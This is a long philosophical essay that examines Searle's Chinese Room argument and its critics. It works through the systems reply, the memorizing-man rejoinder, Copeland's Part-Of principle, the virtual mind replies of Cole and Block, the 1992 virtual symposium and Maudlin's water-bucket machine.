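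Hofstadter and Dennett argue that people who have mastered a second language stop noticing its sounds and hear the meaning directly, as they look through a window without seeing the glass. To get this far, a learner has to connect the new words with the concepts and images he already thinks with, as closely as he has connected the words of his first language. Hofstadter and Dennett suppose that this takes vast changes in how his neurons fire. In their view, the second language changes the underlying machine rather than running on top of the first language like "a kind of software parasite".

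The man in the room undergoes no such change. His rules tell him which Chinese mark to write after which, but they never connect a mark with his own idea of a hamburger. That is why he doesn't understand Chinese, and it has nothing to do with whether programs can understand. A program that taught him the language would have to affect his brain differently from Searle's, which was designed only to tell him what to write.

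The passage also creates a difficulty for Hofstadter and Dennett that they do not discuss. They write that a higher level's ability to alter the levels beneath it is very close to the core of consciousness, and that such mingling of levels is foreign to how programmers currently build software. But they have just explained the man's ignorance by saying that the levels in the room are sealed. If a mind needs a higher level that can alter the levels beneath it, a system with sealed levels looks like a poor candidate.

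Hofstadter and Dennett could answer that only the boundary between the man and the program has to be sealed. Above it, the program might contain many levels that alter one another, for example by rewriting the rules on the paper as the conversation goes on. The man would carry out the rewriting without knowing what it was for. This answer is reasonable, but it requires the man's rules to describe a particular kind of self-altering organization, and producing good answers would not be enough. Hofstadter and Dennett admit that they cannot say exactly what is needed. They call the question of what "level" means "most difficult" and say the meaning is fairly clear only as long as the levels are sealed.

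### Category mistakes and pizza

Searle reviewed *The Mind's I* in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, and the magazine published Dennett's reply in June. The "Reflections" had quoted Searle five times as writing "a few slips of paper" when he had written "bits of paper". Searle charged that Hofstadter and Dennett had fabricated a quotation which said the opposite of what he meant and on which their argument rested. Dennett apologized for the error, called it inadvertent and said that not another word of the "Reflections" had to change. Searle answered that their argument made essential use of the program's size, and that his own statement of the systems reply had made it clear that the program would take up a great many bits of paper. He is right that his mention of a large ledger shows he had not forgotten the program's size, so the phrase is weak evidence about his thinking. That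 doesn't settle what readers picture, but the argument about complexity doesn't need the phrase.

Dennett's main charge in the letter is that Searle makes a "category mistake", a term the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle imagines a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor assumes the University is another building like those he has seen, when it is the way everything he has seen is organized. Seeing more of Oxford would not correct his mistake, because he is wrong about what kind of thing a university is.

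Dennett applies this to his claim that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle had answered in 1980 that he found nothing odd in saying his own brain understands English, and that Dennett might as well insist, "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't." Dennett replies that everything depends on the verb. It is natural to say that a stomach digests pizza, but much less natural to say that it eats pizza, and no part of Searle could be said to enjoy it. Looking for the part of a person that enjoys pizza would be "a fool's errand". Dennett says people make the same error in the other direction when they argue that, because no part of a system understands Chinese, the system doesn't either.

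Searle and Dennett each choose a verb that favors their own side. Searle's "digest" applies to organs and Dennett's "enjoy" applies to whole people or animals, but neither verb settles how "understand" works. Dennett needs less from his example, because he only has to show that some things are true of a whole and of none of its parts. Searle then cannot conclude that the system doesn't understand just because the man doesn't. For that, he would need understanding to be like digestion, which is always done by an organ.

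Ryle's term "category mistake" does not quite fit the room. It would be a category mistake to say that a stomach enjoyed pizza, because a stomach is the wrong kind of thing to enjoy anything. But the man in the room is a person, and people can understand Chinese, even though he doesn't. If he is the wrong place to look for understanding, that is because of his role in the system rather than the kind of thing he is. Someone who shares Dennett's attachment to ordinary usage might even turn the charge around, since we say that people understand languages, and we don't ordinarily call a man together with his papers a person. Dennett's simpler point about parts and wholes is stronger.

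Dennett thinks "the conjunction of a person and bits of paper" does not sound very different from a person alone, so he suggests replacing the bits of paper with the Library of Congress and all its staff. He thinks this sounds like a system that might have powers none of its parts has. It is also a fairer comparison, he thinks, because Searle's program would be many orders of magnitude grander than anything programmers had yet written. Searle had told him in a private letter that all the paper in the world adds nothing to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain. Dennett replies that nobody said it did, and that the powers he has in mind would belong to the whole system without adding to the man's own.

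### Three claims about levels

When Hofstadter and Dennett accuse Searle of confusing levels, they combine three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The man is the wrong one to ask whether anything in the room understands Chinese.
- A whole can have properties that none of its parts has.
- This whole, consisting of the man, the rules, the papers and the process of using them, does understand Chinese.

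Hofstadter and Dennett's virtual machines, two points of view and contrast with learning a second language all give good reasons to expect the man not to understand Chinese even if the system does. This counts against Searle even if they don't show that the system understands. Similarly, if a thermometer would read zero whether or not there was a fire in the next room, its reading is no evidence that there is no fire, and we can know this without knowing whether there is one. Step 4 of Searle's argument therefore needs support other than the man's report.

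The claim that a whole can have properties its parts lack hardly needs an argument. The clerk's procedure adds numbers although no single step does, and *Responding to Searle* points out that a human being described only as a load of carbon and oxygen molecules would not seem able to understand anything either. Searle accepts the claim too. In his answer to Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he treats liquidity as a real feature of water at a higher level than its molecules.

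Hofstadter and Dennett mostly assume that the system understands. The "Reflections" end by saying that we will find out whether programmed machines have what a mind requires by talking to them and listening carefully. But Searle built the room to show that good answers can come from something that understands nothing, so the woman's good answers cannot by themselves refute him. Dennett's letter contains the beginnings of an argument. He writes that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food, and that likewise anything that could control a body in every respect as a brain does would give it a mind, in the only sense of "mind" he thinks makes sense. The argument assumes that controlling behaviour is all that matters about a brain, which Searle denies. It also concerns a machine that controls a whole body, while the room only exchanges text.

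Some versions of the reply are more guarded. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) argued in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that the process the man carries out understands Chinese, but only if it meets certain other conditions for understanding. Dennett later insisted that he had never offered an imagined conversation with such a system as proof that computers understand. He meant that even someone who has no idea whether so complex a system would understand can see that Searle reached his "obvious" conclusion by imagining too simple a case.

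## Whether the system could understand if the man does not

In 1980, Searle answered the systems reply by supposing that the man memorizes the rules and the data banks of Chinese symbols, and does all the calculations in his head. The man could then work outdoors, answering written questions in Chinese by following the rules from memory. Searle says he would still understand no Chinese. Since the whole system is now inside the man, Searle concludes that it would not understand Chinese either.

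This internalization rejoinder is meant to repair step 4 of Searle's argument, that the man has everything relevant to understanding that a computer running the program has. Hofstadter and Dennett could say that the man in the room corresponded only to the processor, but when he works outdoors, he has the memory and the program in his own head.

### The principle behind the rejoinder

Searle gives his reason in a few words: "the system is just a part of him." Written out, the inference is:

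1. The man does not understand Chinese.
2. The system is part of the man.
3. Therefore the system does not understand Chinese.

The conclusion does not follow from these two premises alone. For example, a man who does not weigh three pounds can have a brain that does. Searle also needs the premise that if something is not true of a person, it is not true of any part of him, or at least that this holds for understanding. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland (1993) calls this the Part-Of principle and states it for abilities, so that if a person cannot do something, no part of him can. Adding this premise makes the argument valid, but Copeland points out that Searle never says why he thinks it is true.

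Searle would not need the principle if the man and the system were now the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rejoinder as if they were, calling the man "the entire system". But the man existed before he memorized the rules and would survive forgetting them. He also remembers his childhood, while a procedure for answering questions in Chinese does not have a childhood to remember. According to the encyclopedia, Block and the philosopher David Cole deny that the man becomes the system, and compare the result to multiple personality. Searle himself calls the system "part" of the man, which is more accurate and commits him to the principle.

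The principle is tempting because we credit people with much of what their organs do. Searle's stomach digests pizza, so Searle digests pizza, and if he could not digest it, no part of him could. He also said that his brain understands English. If a person always understood whatever a part of him understood, the man would understand anything the system did, and his failure to understand would show that the system did not understand either.

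The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another way to support the rejoinder. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man called Otto, who has lost much of his memory and relies on a notebook instead. If a person can regain an ability by putting information outside his head, then perhaps Searle's man can gain the system's abilities by memorizing its rules and notes. This is plausible for recall, since someone who memorized Otto's notebook could recall what was in it. It is less clear for Turing's paper chess machine. Someone who memorized its instructions could produce the right moves and win games without knowing that chess exists, and it is hard to say whether he would know how to play.

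### Parts that can do what the person cannot

Copeland offers a counterexample to the principle. He imagines AI researchers who kidnap a man called X and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without impairing any of his abilities. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The researchers type in a formula, wires carry it to that area of cortex, and the output appears on a screen. X watches the screen and sees only meaningless symbols. So a part of X can prove theorems that X himself cannot.

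Searle could insist that X can prove them after all, because a part of him can. X would deny this, and Copeland argues that Searle cannot dismiss X's denial without also dismissing the memorizer's denial that he understands Chinese, which Searle treats as conclusive. Defending the principle this way would therefore mean giving up his evidence for the first premise.

In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, the computer scientist Robert Damper calls a similar story in a book by Copeland "wildly imaginative and totally implausible". Copeland also gives an everyday example in a 2002 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. He says that modules in our brains solve tensor equations, which enables us to catch cricket balls. A child can run to where the ball will come down without being able to solve these equations or knowing that anything in her head does.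 Searle allows that an adding machine has calculating capacities although it doesn't know what a number is, and a part of the child's brain could have them in the same sense. This answers the objection that her neurons don't really solve equations and only behave in a way that we can describe with equations, so the principle is false for calculation.

Searle could still say that the principle holds for understanding. Copeland does not think this will help, because he thinks the principle fails for any ability that a part of a person has, provided that the part's output goes directly into the outside world. He imagines researchers getting X's liver to emulate a brain, with its own inputs and outputs. Searle would reply that a liver that merely ran a program would understand nothing, but we can change the example to avoid this objection. Suppose surgeons place a Chinese speaker's living brain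 in the man's abdomen and connect it to a camera and a keyboard, but not to his own brain. According to Searle, brains have the causal powers that produce understanding, so this one would understand Chinese while the man did not. Someone might object that the second brain is only inside the man and is not part of him. But Searle's 1980 text uses the two descriptions interchangeably, and he would have to explain why the memorized system is part of the man in some stronger sense.

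One relevant difference between these cases and Searle's is that the cortex, the liver and the second brain work without their owner's help, whereas the memorizing man carries out every step himself, with full attention, and writes down every answer. Searle could retreat to a narrower principle, that when a person consciously performs all the operations, nothing in him understands what he does not. The physicist Roger Penrose has a similar intuition. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds it very implausible that a person's carrying out an algorithm could involve an understanding that "does not impinge in any way upon his own consciousness".

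This narrower principle is the most plausible one available to Searle, but it also needs support. The clerk from the adding example could memorize her eight rules, work through them consciously in her head and still not know that she was adding. Understanding may differ from addition in this respect, but Searle would have to show that it does.

### Haugeland on the memorizing man

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in 2002 that the memorizing man does not test the theory Searle meant to test. Searle had set out to imagine his own mind working as the theory says. According to Haugeland, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he instead asks what it would be like to consciously carry out, in his own mind, operations that the theory says are sufficient to implement "another mind".

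Strong AI holds that running a suitable program is enough for understanding. If that is true, Searle understands English because his brain runs such a program, which he does not consult or even know about. If he also consciously followed a program for Chinese, the theory predicts that this second program would produce an understanding of Chinese that was not his. We should therefore expect him to report that he understands no Chinese, even if the theory is true.

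Haugeland's criticism is effective against the rejoinder as a test of the theory, but it gives no reason to believe that the man's head would really contain another mind. Many people find that separate claim harder to accept than anything in Searle's story.

### The Chinese subsystem and the English subsystem

Searle foresaw that some opponents would distinguish two subsystems in the man, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. In the version of this reply he discusses, they admit that the man does not understand Chinese as a native speaker does, since he doesn't know that the story is about restaurants and hamburgers. But they say that the man "as a formal symbol manipulation system" does understand Chinese, and that the two subsystems have little to do with each other.

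Searle answers that the English and Chinese subsystems are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, and that it is answering questions by drawing inferences from what it has read. The Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the Chinese subsystem is part of the English one, because it consists of following rules written in English.

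Searle's reply is a good answer to the opponents he describes. If they grant that the Chinese subsystem does not know what the stories are about, they have given up most of what anyone means by understanding a story. The man's grasp of English also differs from his grasp of Chinese. If he were hungry and passed a stall with an English sign for hamburgers, he would know he could get lunch there. If the sign were in Chinese, he could only look up which symbol comes next.

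If asked in Chinese whether the story was about a restaurant, the system would say that it was, and would go on to discuss restaurants sensibly. Searle cannot reply that the system knows only which squiggle follows which, because that describes what the man knows. Searle himself switches from the system to the man when, after describing what the Chinese subsystem knows, he continues with "All he knows is". If the system understands nothing, it does not know even which squiggle follows which, and if it does understand, it knows more than that. We cannot tell which is the case from the man's knowledge of the rules.

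The point that one subsystem is part of the other also proves little. An emulated PC does everything through a Mac program, but it can still run software that the Mac cannot run directly. The Chinese subsystem depends on the man's English in much the same way, since he could not follow the rules without it. This dependence would limit what the system can understand only if some version of the Part-Of principle were true.

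### The objection that nobody could memorize the program

Hofstadter and Dennett estimated that the man would have to memorize millions or billions of pages. In his April 1982 review in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that, as near as he could tell, their only reply to his rejoinder was that no normal human being could do this. He called this reply "quite true, but also quite irrelevant", because his point was that syntax alone does not yield semantics.

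Hofstadter had made a more interesting version of the objection in his 1980 commentary. As Damper quotes him, he accuses Searle of inviting readers to identify with "a non-human which he lightly passes off as a human". Anyone who could memorize the whole program and run it fast enough to converse would have a mind very unlike ours, so readers who put themselves in his place are imagining a mind unlike his.

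Searle is right that the feat need not be possible. Strong AI is a claim about anything that runs the program, so an imaginary being who ran it without understanding would still be a counterexample. According to Damper, the philosopher John Preston compares the case to Einstein's asking what we would observe if we rode on the front of a beam of light, which nobody can do either. Damper replies that physics has established theory to guide such thought experiments, and that there is no such theory of minds. He thinks it is at least as hard to say what it would be like to be the man outdoors as to say what it is like to be a bat, Thomas Nagel's example of an experience we cannot imagine from our own case.

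Damper also thinks that rote learning may sometimes lead to understanding. As a child he memorized multiplication tables, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. He admits that a child has a teacher who encourages understanding, while the man does not know that he is answering questions. This difference matters because a child can lay out three rows of four buttons and count twelve, but the man has nothing to check his symbols against. So it is reasonable to believe Searle's claim that the man would not learn Chinese, even if we cannot tell what it would be like to be him.

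### What Searle wrote in 1980 and 1982

In the original version of the argument, the man stays in the room as part of the system, and Searle infers from the man's failure to understand that the system does not understand either. This inference from part to whole runs in the opposite direction to the rejoinder's. Copeland compares it with arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, who cleans for the company, has never done so. According to Damper, Copeland's example in his 2002 paper was that a clerk's lack of taxable assets in Japan does not imply that her organization has none.

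Damper objects that an organization can have taxable assets only because company law created it to act as a proxy for individuals, and nothing similar is true of the room. But Copeland's example only has to show that the form of the argument is invalid, and how companies come to own things doesn't affect that. Searle's complaint is better: Copeland's version leaves out step 4. If the computer has nothing relevant that the man lacks, the conclusion follows. But defenders of the systems reply deny that the computer has nothing relevant that the man lacks, and Searle gave no reason to believe it in the case of the room.

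| | In the room | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| How the man and the system are related | The man is part of the system | The system is part of the man |
| What Searle infers | The larger thing does not understand because a part of it does not | The part does not understand because the larger thing does not |
| Copeland's counterexample | The cleaner and the company | X and the area of his cortex |
| What is wrong with the inference, according to Copeland | It is invalid without a further premise | It is valid once the Part-Of principle is added, but the principle is false |

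In a June 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle responded to Dennett, who had accused him of arguing that the whole system does not understand because none of its parts does. Searle replied that this "is not and has never been my argument". He said the distinction between the two levels is valid but irrelevant, because "neither level has any way of attaching any meanings to the Chinese symbols". The question for him was how any system, even one as big as the Library of Congress, could do so.

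Taken literally, Searle's denial that he ever argued from part to whole is consistent with what he wrote in 1980 about the man who memorizes the system, because in that case the system is part of the man. But "never" is too strong, because he had first argued that the computer doesn't understand since the man in the room doesn't. If the man corresponds only to the processor, that is an inference from a part to the whole. Dennett's charge fits this first argument, but he was wrong to treat it as an answer to the argument about the memorizing man as well.

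Searle's denial that the dispute is about what wholes and parts can have in common fits less well with the rest of the letter. To explain his objection, he quotes a passage from his April review, which says that the system has syntax but no semantics and that "you can see this by simply imagining that the man internalizes the whole system". The passage then repeats his 1980 inference that the system cannot understand, because the man doesn't understand and nothing in the system is outside him. That inference relies on a claim about what wholes and parts can have in common.

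We can make the two texts consistent by treating the memorizing man as an illustration. On this reading, Searle argues that no formal process can give meaning to symbols, whether it takes place in a man, a room or a library. The man only helps us picture such a process with nothing left outside it. This is probably what Searle meant by 1982, and it avoids Copeland's objections because it does not need the Part-Of principle. But then the man's ignorance does not support Searle's conclusion. The argument depends entirely on the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which the room was supposed to establish.

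### Who has to prove what

Searle's remaining charge is that the systems reply begs the question. He asks what independent reason there is to say that the man contains a subsystem that understands Chinese, and finds only that the man has a program and passes the Turing test. But whether passing the test is enough for understanding is part of the dispute. In his example, two "systems" pass it, one for English and one for Chinese, and he argues that only the first understands. His opponents cannot answer him just by insisting that both must understand because both pass.

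Searle adds that the same reasoning would imply that stomachs, hearts and livers understand. This argument is less convincing than the charge itself, because no stomach has held a conversation in Chinese. Searle expects this kind of answer and replies that people could treat the input and output of his digestive organs as information if they wanted to.

Critics of Searle have accepted the main charge, that the systems reply begs the question. Copeland agrees with it and does not claim that the system understands. He thinks that in the case of Schank's program it does not. He argues only that Searle's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Damper sees little difference between this argument and the systems reply, provided the reply is only that understanding could reside in the system. He is right about that weaker claim, but the systems reply as Searle reports it is that the system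 does understand, and anyone who claims this has to give a reason.

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, argues that the story of the room shows at most that the man lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. To reach his conclusion, Searle needs the further premise that, if the man lacks them, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer says that Searle offers no substantive argument for this premise and cannot call it a logical truth without begging the question.

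Shaffer also argues that the premise is false. He describes a possible world with a law of nature by which meaning emerges from sufficiently rich systems of syntax. Nothing in the story of the room rules out such a world, and he notes that it might be ours. Searle can reply that if a program needs a special law of nature to produce meaning, it is not sufficient by itself, and that he never claimed a running computer could not have mental states for some further reason. Shaffer is more convincing when he asks for an argument for the premise than when he tries to show that there cannot be one.

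Supporters of strong AI say that the right program is sufficient for understanding, and finding a mistake in Searle's argument would not establish this. Searle says that no program could be sufficient, so he has to rule out understanding in the system as well as in the man, and the example of the memorizing man does not rule out both. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who considers the outdoor version decisive, calls the suggestion of another understanding system inside the man ad hoc. But he also writes, as Damper quotes him, that such speculations show "only that the CRA [Chinese Room argument] is not a proof". Damper thinks Searle's critics would heartily agree. Someone who merely finds it unlikely that a set of memorized rules understands Chinese can accept Harnad's point and keep that opinion, but Searle needs a proof because he claimed to have shown that programs could not be sufficient.

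## The view that the program creates a second mind

Defenders of the systems reply say that the man and his papers together understand Chinese. Other critics of Searle think neither the man nor the whole room does. In their view, if anything understands Chinese, it is a virtual mind created by running the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply.

### Housekeepers and passengers

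Two of the commentaries printed with Searle's article in 1980 already contain the idea. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, objected to Searle's remark that nothing in the memorized system was outside "him", because he doubted that there was a single "him" to ask. In a mock quotation from a magazine dated 2080, he described the "single-agent fallacy", the belief that one agent in each mind does all the believing. He thought ordinary minds consist of parts that interpret and misinterpret one another. If a mind split so that one part only did "causal housekeeping" for the other, he supposed that each would have its own experience, perhaps on a different time scale. It would then be no surprise that the part doing the housekeeping did not understand Chinese.

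Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, at the University of Sussex, agreed with Searle that existing programs do not understand. They wrote that understanding a sentence requires a process that can interact with beliefs, motives, perceptions and decisions. Searle's man handles his symbols correctly, but he will not go home if he is told in Chinese that his house is on fire. Unlike Searle, they thought a program could specify all of this, including the motives.

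Searle could run the bigger program too, and report that he had acquired no new beliefs or desires. Sloman and Croucher expected this answer, and replied that he was assuming, without argument, that no other mind could depend on his mental processes without his knowing. They argued that if he carried out the whole program, mental processes would occur that he knew nothing about. He would have no better grounds for denying them than for denying another person's mental processes after reading a detailed account of the electrical and chemical events in that person's brain. If the rules used what Searle saw around him, the second mind, which they called a "passenger", might learn about him from his behaviour and from what other people said, while he never suspected that it existed.

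Sloman and Croucher are right that Searle had given no argument for this assumption. But their claim that the mental processes would occur follows from their theory of mind, which Searle rejects. The passenger example illustrates that theory but doesn't support it.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy called the memorizing man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. The two seem to take turns using one body in Stevenson's novel, but McCarthy noted that in Searle's case, Hyde carries out a program that specifies Jekyll. Jekyll therefore needs Hyde to be at work, while Hyde doesn't need Jekyll.

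### Why the room need not understand

Searle had mocked the idea that a person and some bits of paper could jointly understand Chinese. Someone who gives the virtual mind reply can agree that this would be odd, because on their view the man's work with the papers produces a mind that is not the man, the papers or the two combined. An emulated PC is similarly distinct from the Mac that hosts it. When the PC crashes, the Mac has not crashed, and neither has the Mac together with its disk and power supply, even though each of the PC's states depends on something in the Mac's memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the claim in dispute is then that running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, rather than that the system understands Chinese.

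The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 1996 that the room might contain "two mental systems" in one place. Each would depend on its own pattern of organization, and the man would only keep the Chinese speaker's pattern going.

This view also limits what Searle's internalization rejoinder can show. Searle has the man keep the rules and notes in his head, so that no part of the system is outside him. But if the mind was never identical with the system, putting the whole system inside the man does not make the man identical with that mind.

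The virtual mind reply is close to Hofstadter and Dennett's view, despite the different labels. They used virtual machines to explain their view, and the Chinese-speaking woman with her own point of view is effectively a virtual mind, though not called one. But supporters of their reply attributed the understanding to "the system", which invited Searle to ask how bits of paper could help. The virtual mind reply avoids that question, but it has the odd implication that a second individual, with tastes and memories, may exist in a room that contains one human being.

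### One man and two speakers

David Cole argued that any mind the program creates would have to belong to someone other than the man in the room. His main statement of the argument is "Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity" (1991). At a philosophy conference in 1990, before the paper was published, Rapaport gave a generally sympathetic commentary on it, "Computer Processes and Virtual Persons".

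According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole first complains that Searle says too little about the conversation. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people's visits to restaurants. A program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Like the favourite colour in Searle's own example, the answers would not be the man's, and they would reflect none of his traits except his industriousness.

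Cole then adds a second language. Suppose the rules also enable the man to answer questions in Korean. The Chinese answers express admiration for Mao, describe a childhood in Harbin, and include a denial that the speaker knows any Korean. The Korean answers express contempt for Mao, describe a childhood in Busan, and include a denial that the speaker knows any Chinese. Cole's argument relies on the principle that if A and B are the same thing, whatever is true of A is true of B. With its steps written out, it goes roughly like this:

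1. Suppose that running the program creates someone who understands Chinese but not Korean, and someone who understands Korean but not Chinese.
2. Nobody can both understand Korean and not understand it, so these are two individuals.
3. If both were the man, they would be the same individual. So they are not both the man.
4. By the same reasoning, they are not both the room.
5. Neither speaker has a better claim than the other to be the man or the room. So neither speaker is the man or the room.

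The last step is needed because the first four would allow one of the speakers, say the Chinese one, to be identical with the room. There is also a shorter argument that the man is neither speaker, because he understands neither language.

A defender of the plain systems reply can resist step 4. The man, the Chinese rules and their notes make up one collection of things, and the man, the Korean rules and their notes make up another. These collections overlap but are not the same, so each speaker could be identical with one of them. This works well if the two languages have separate rule books. But the encyclopedia describes Cole's case as a single, suitably structured program that answers in both languages. If the two speakers share most of their rules, and even the same pages, it is hard to find two collections of parts to identify them with, because the speakers then differ mostly in how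 the man uses the pages over time. Cole takes cases like this to imply that minds and persons in general are more abstract than the physical systems that realize them.

One could also dispute step 1. The only evidence for two speakers is that the answers differ and that each set includes a denial of knowing the other language. A bilingual con man could produce the same evidence, and on the plain systems view, so could a room that understood both languages but kept two separate sets of records.

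Even if we ignore these difficulties, the argument shows only that if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person is not the man. It doesn't show that the program creates anyone. Cole compares the speakers to two characters in a video game. One is clever and fluent in Chinese, and the other is stupid and speaks only English, so their traits cannot both belong to the console. The comparison supports his point about identity, but few people think such characters understand anything, so it also shows the limits of that point.

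The conditional still damages Searle's argument, because it makes the man's testimony unimportant. Evidence about whether the program creates anyone has to come from elsewhere. According to the encyclopedia, Christian Kaernbach reported an empirical test of the virtual mind theory in 2005, with negative results. Any such test is difficult because, if the theory is true, the person running the program would notice nothing.

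### Two persons in one head

Block applied similar reasoning to the man who memorizes the rules, comparing him to someone with multiple personalities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one person in the head, Searle, speaks only English, and the other speaks only Chinese. The Chinese system is a part of Searle rather than Searle himself, so his not knowing at all what the Chinese answers mean does not show that nobody understands them.

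Block's version is closer to the systems reply than Cole's argument from two speakers is, because it still treats the Chinese speaker as part of the man. It also depends on a comparison with multiple personality that fits only partly. Neither personality is usually thought to need to work to keep the other in existence, but the man produces the Chinese speaker by hours of deliberate effort, and if he stops, the Chinese answers stop too. Donald Perlis, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought this difference was the key to the dispute.

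### The symposium of 1992

*Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (1992) is a debate that Hayes, Harnad, Perlis and Block conducted electronically. Perlis opened with an idea he had extended from Tim Maudlin's "Computation and Consciousness" (1989). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maudlin's paper cites Minsky, as well as Sloman and Croucher, and says that Searle has "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

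Perlis argued that Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, which produces another mind by working through the rules. He compared these levels to the layers of code in a computer, where each layer carries out the one above it. He named the second mind Virtual Jah-Sur. Searle might painstakingly move his mouth to make noises that seemed odd to him, while Jah-Sur would know that they were Mandarin words but be unaware of the effort.

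Stevan Harnad objected that nobody had given a reason to believe that brains generate minds by manipulating symbols. Brains also do many other things, such as converting light into nerve signals. Until someone gave such a reason, he said, a "virtual mind" was only a symbol system that people could systematically interpret as if it had a mind. Perlis answered that he had not claimed to prove the computational theory and was only disputing Searle's claim to have disproved it.

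Harnad accepted that a thought experiment could not be a proof, and even that memorizing the rules might conceivably create a second mind. But he argued that we also cannot prove that a stone does not understand Chinese, and we still reasonably conclude that it doesn't. He thought Searle's argument showed that a plausible theory has an implausible consequence. Perlis replied that this consequence, that a mind arises at a higher level, was the theory itself. Anyone who found it implausible, he argued, had disbelieved the theory from the start, and the thought experiment gave them no further reason to reject it.

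According to Harnad, nobody before Searle could check from the inside whether a computer that conversed well understood anything. Searle provided what Harnad called a "periscope" by pointing out that a person could run the same program and truthfully report that he understood nothing. Perlis thought this periscope pointed at the wrong level. He imagined someone following rules about individual pixels and motor commands. This produces brilliant chess, but the person has no idea that a game is going on. Perlis thought nobody would deny that chess was being played, though not by the person following the rules.

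Harnad denied that a chess program plays chess, because someone has to do the playing and in a program there is "nobody home". He also argued that levels had nothing to do with the person's ignorance, because even someone with rules about whole moves would not recognize chess if the symbols were in an unfamiliar code. This is true, but it hardly helps Searle. If unfamiliar notation is enough to hide a game from the person who carries out the moves, we can infer even less from his ignorance about what else is going on.

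Harnad's more serious objection is that people read the mind into the symbols. In *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, Harnad (1990) describes someone who projects an interpretation onto tea leaves or a dream and, when asked to justify it, offers more of the same interpretation. In the symposium he granted that a program able to converse could be interpreted far more extensively than a stone could. But he said that if we treat this as real understanding, we abandon the distinction between being something and being interpretable as that thing, and should also give up the distinction between real and simulated fires. Cole's two speakers are open to this objection because we learn about their memories and opinions only by interpreting the answers.

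Patrick Hayes, the fourth participant, asked Harnad whether it was a fantasy to say that his Mac was running Microsoft Word. It was not, even though nobody would find Word by looking at the circuits. Hayes's example shows that some things that exist only at the level of software are real. But it does not settle whether a mind is like Word, which a computer can actually run, or like a fire, which a computer can only simulate.

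### Whether the man is the computer

Hayes also thought Searle's argument failed, but for a reason that Perlis did not accept. Hayes denied that the man runs the program at all. When an instruction reaches a computer's processor, the circuits change state in a way that causes the next step, without the computer reading the instruction and obeying it. The man reads a rule, understands it and decides to follow it, and he can always do something else instead. Hayes compared him to a programmer who looks for an error by working through the code with pencil and paper. The programmer is simulating a computer that runs the program. If the man is doing the same, his failure to understand is not evidence about programs that are actually running.

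Hayes allowed one exception. The man might memorize the rules so thoroughly that they came to control him directly. Hayes thought the man would then fall into something like a coma while the Chinese speaker took over his mouth, ears and attention, and that it would be natural to describe this as a split personality. To test for this, Hayes suggested asking the man a question in Chinese and, while he is working on it, asking him in English how it is going. If he says "Shut up" because he is trying to keep track of the rules, nothing is running the program.

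Block replied that no coma is needed, because deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that follows them. The "Shut up" would show that the man was a defective realization of the program, but he would still be a realization of it. Perlis pointed out that computers also interrupt programs. An operating system can set one aside to work on another, and a user can stop one and resume it later, but nobody concludes that the program was never running. Harnad, who disagreed with Perlis and Block about almost everything else, agreed with them here. He saw no difference between a finger and a machine moving a bead on an abacus. Whether something is running a program should not depend on whether any part of it thinks.

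Hayes answered that the computational theory exists to explain how a purely physical machine could do something meaningful. An account that relies on a little man who reads and understands leaves a mind unexplained where there should be only circuits. As an example, he imagined someone selling a word processor that corrected grammar only when Searle was inside it.

This is a good requirement for an explanation of understanding, but strong AI also includes the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding, whatever runs it. If the man goes through the right states in the right order because of the rules, it seems arbitrary to exclude him for doing so willingly. Hayes admitted that his notion of running a program was not yet exact. Without a more exact one, Block's position is more convincing, and critics of Searle do better to accept that the man runs the program and deny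 that he is the one who would understand.

### Maudlin's water machine

Maudlin defended the possibility of a second mind against Searle, but he also argued against the theory under which that mind would arise. This argument concerns conscious experience and depends on what must happen physically when a program runs. He imagined a machine called Olympia, which carries out a computation by moving water between buckets.

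Maudlin assumes that whether something is conscious during a given period depends on its physical activity during that period. Whether it is running a program also depends on what would have happened if the input had been different. Olympia goes through one fixed series of movements, which match the program's steps for one particular input. Extra machinery would take over if the input were different, but in the actual run the input is the expected one, so this machinery never moves. The whole arrangement runs the program only if the extra machinery is connected and not jammed. The same water moves in the same way whether or not the machinery is jammed. If consciousness depends on the activity, jamming the idle machinery cannot affect it, so running the program cannot be what produces consciousness.

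The same problem arises in Searle's room. Suppose the man needs only a small fraction of his pages for an afternoon's conversation, and someone burns the rest that morning. He makes the same movements he would have made with the full set. But he is no longer running the original program, because he could not have answered any other questions. If a virtual mind exists because he is running that program, then burning pages he was never going to read has prevented it from existing.

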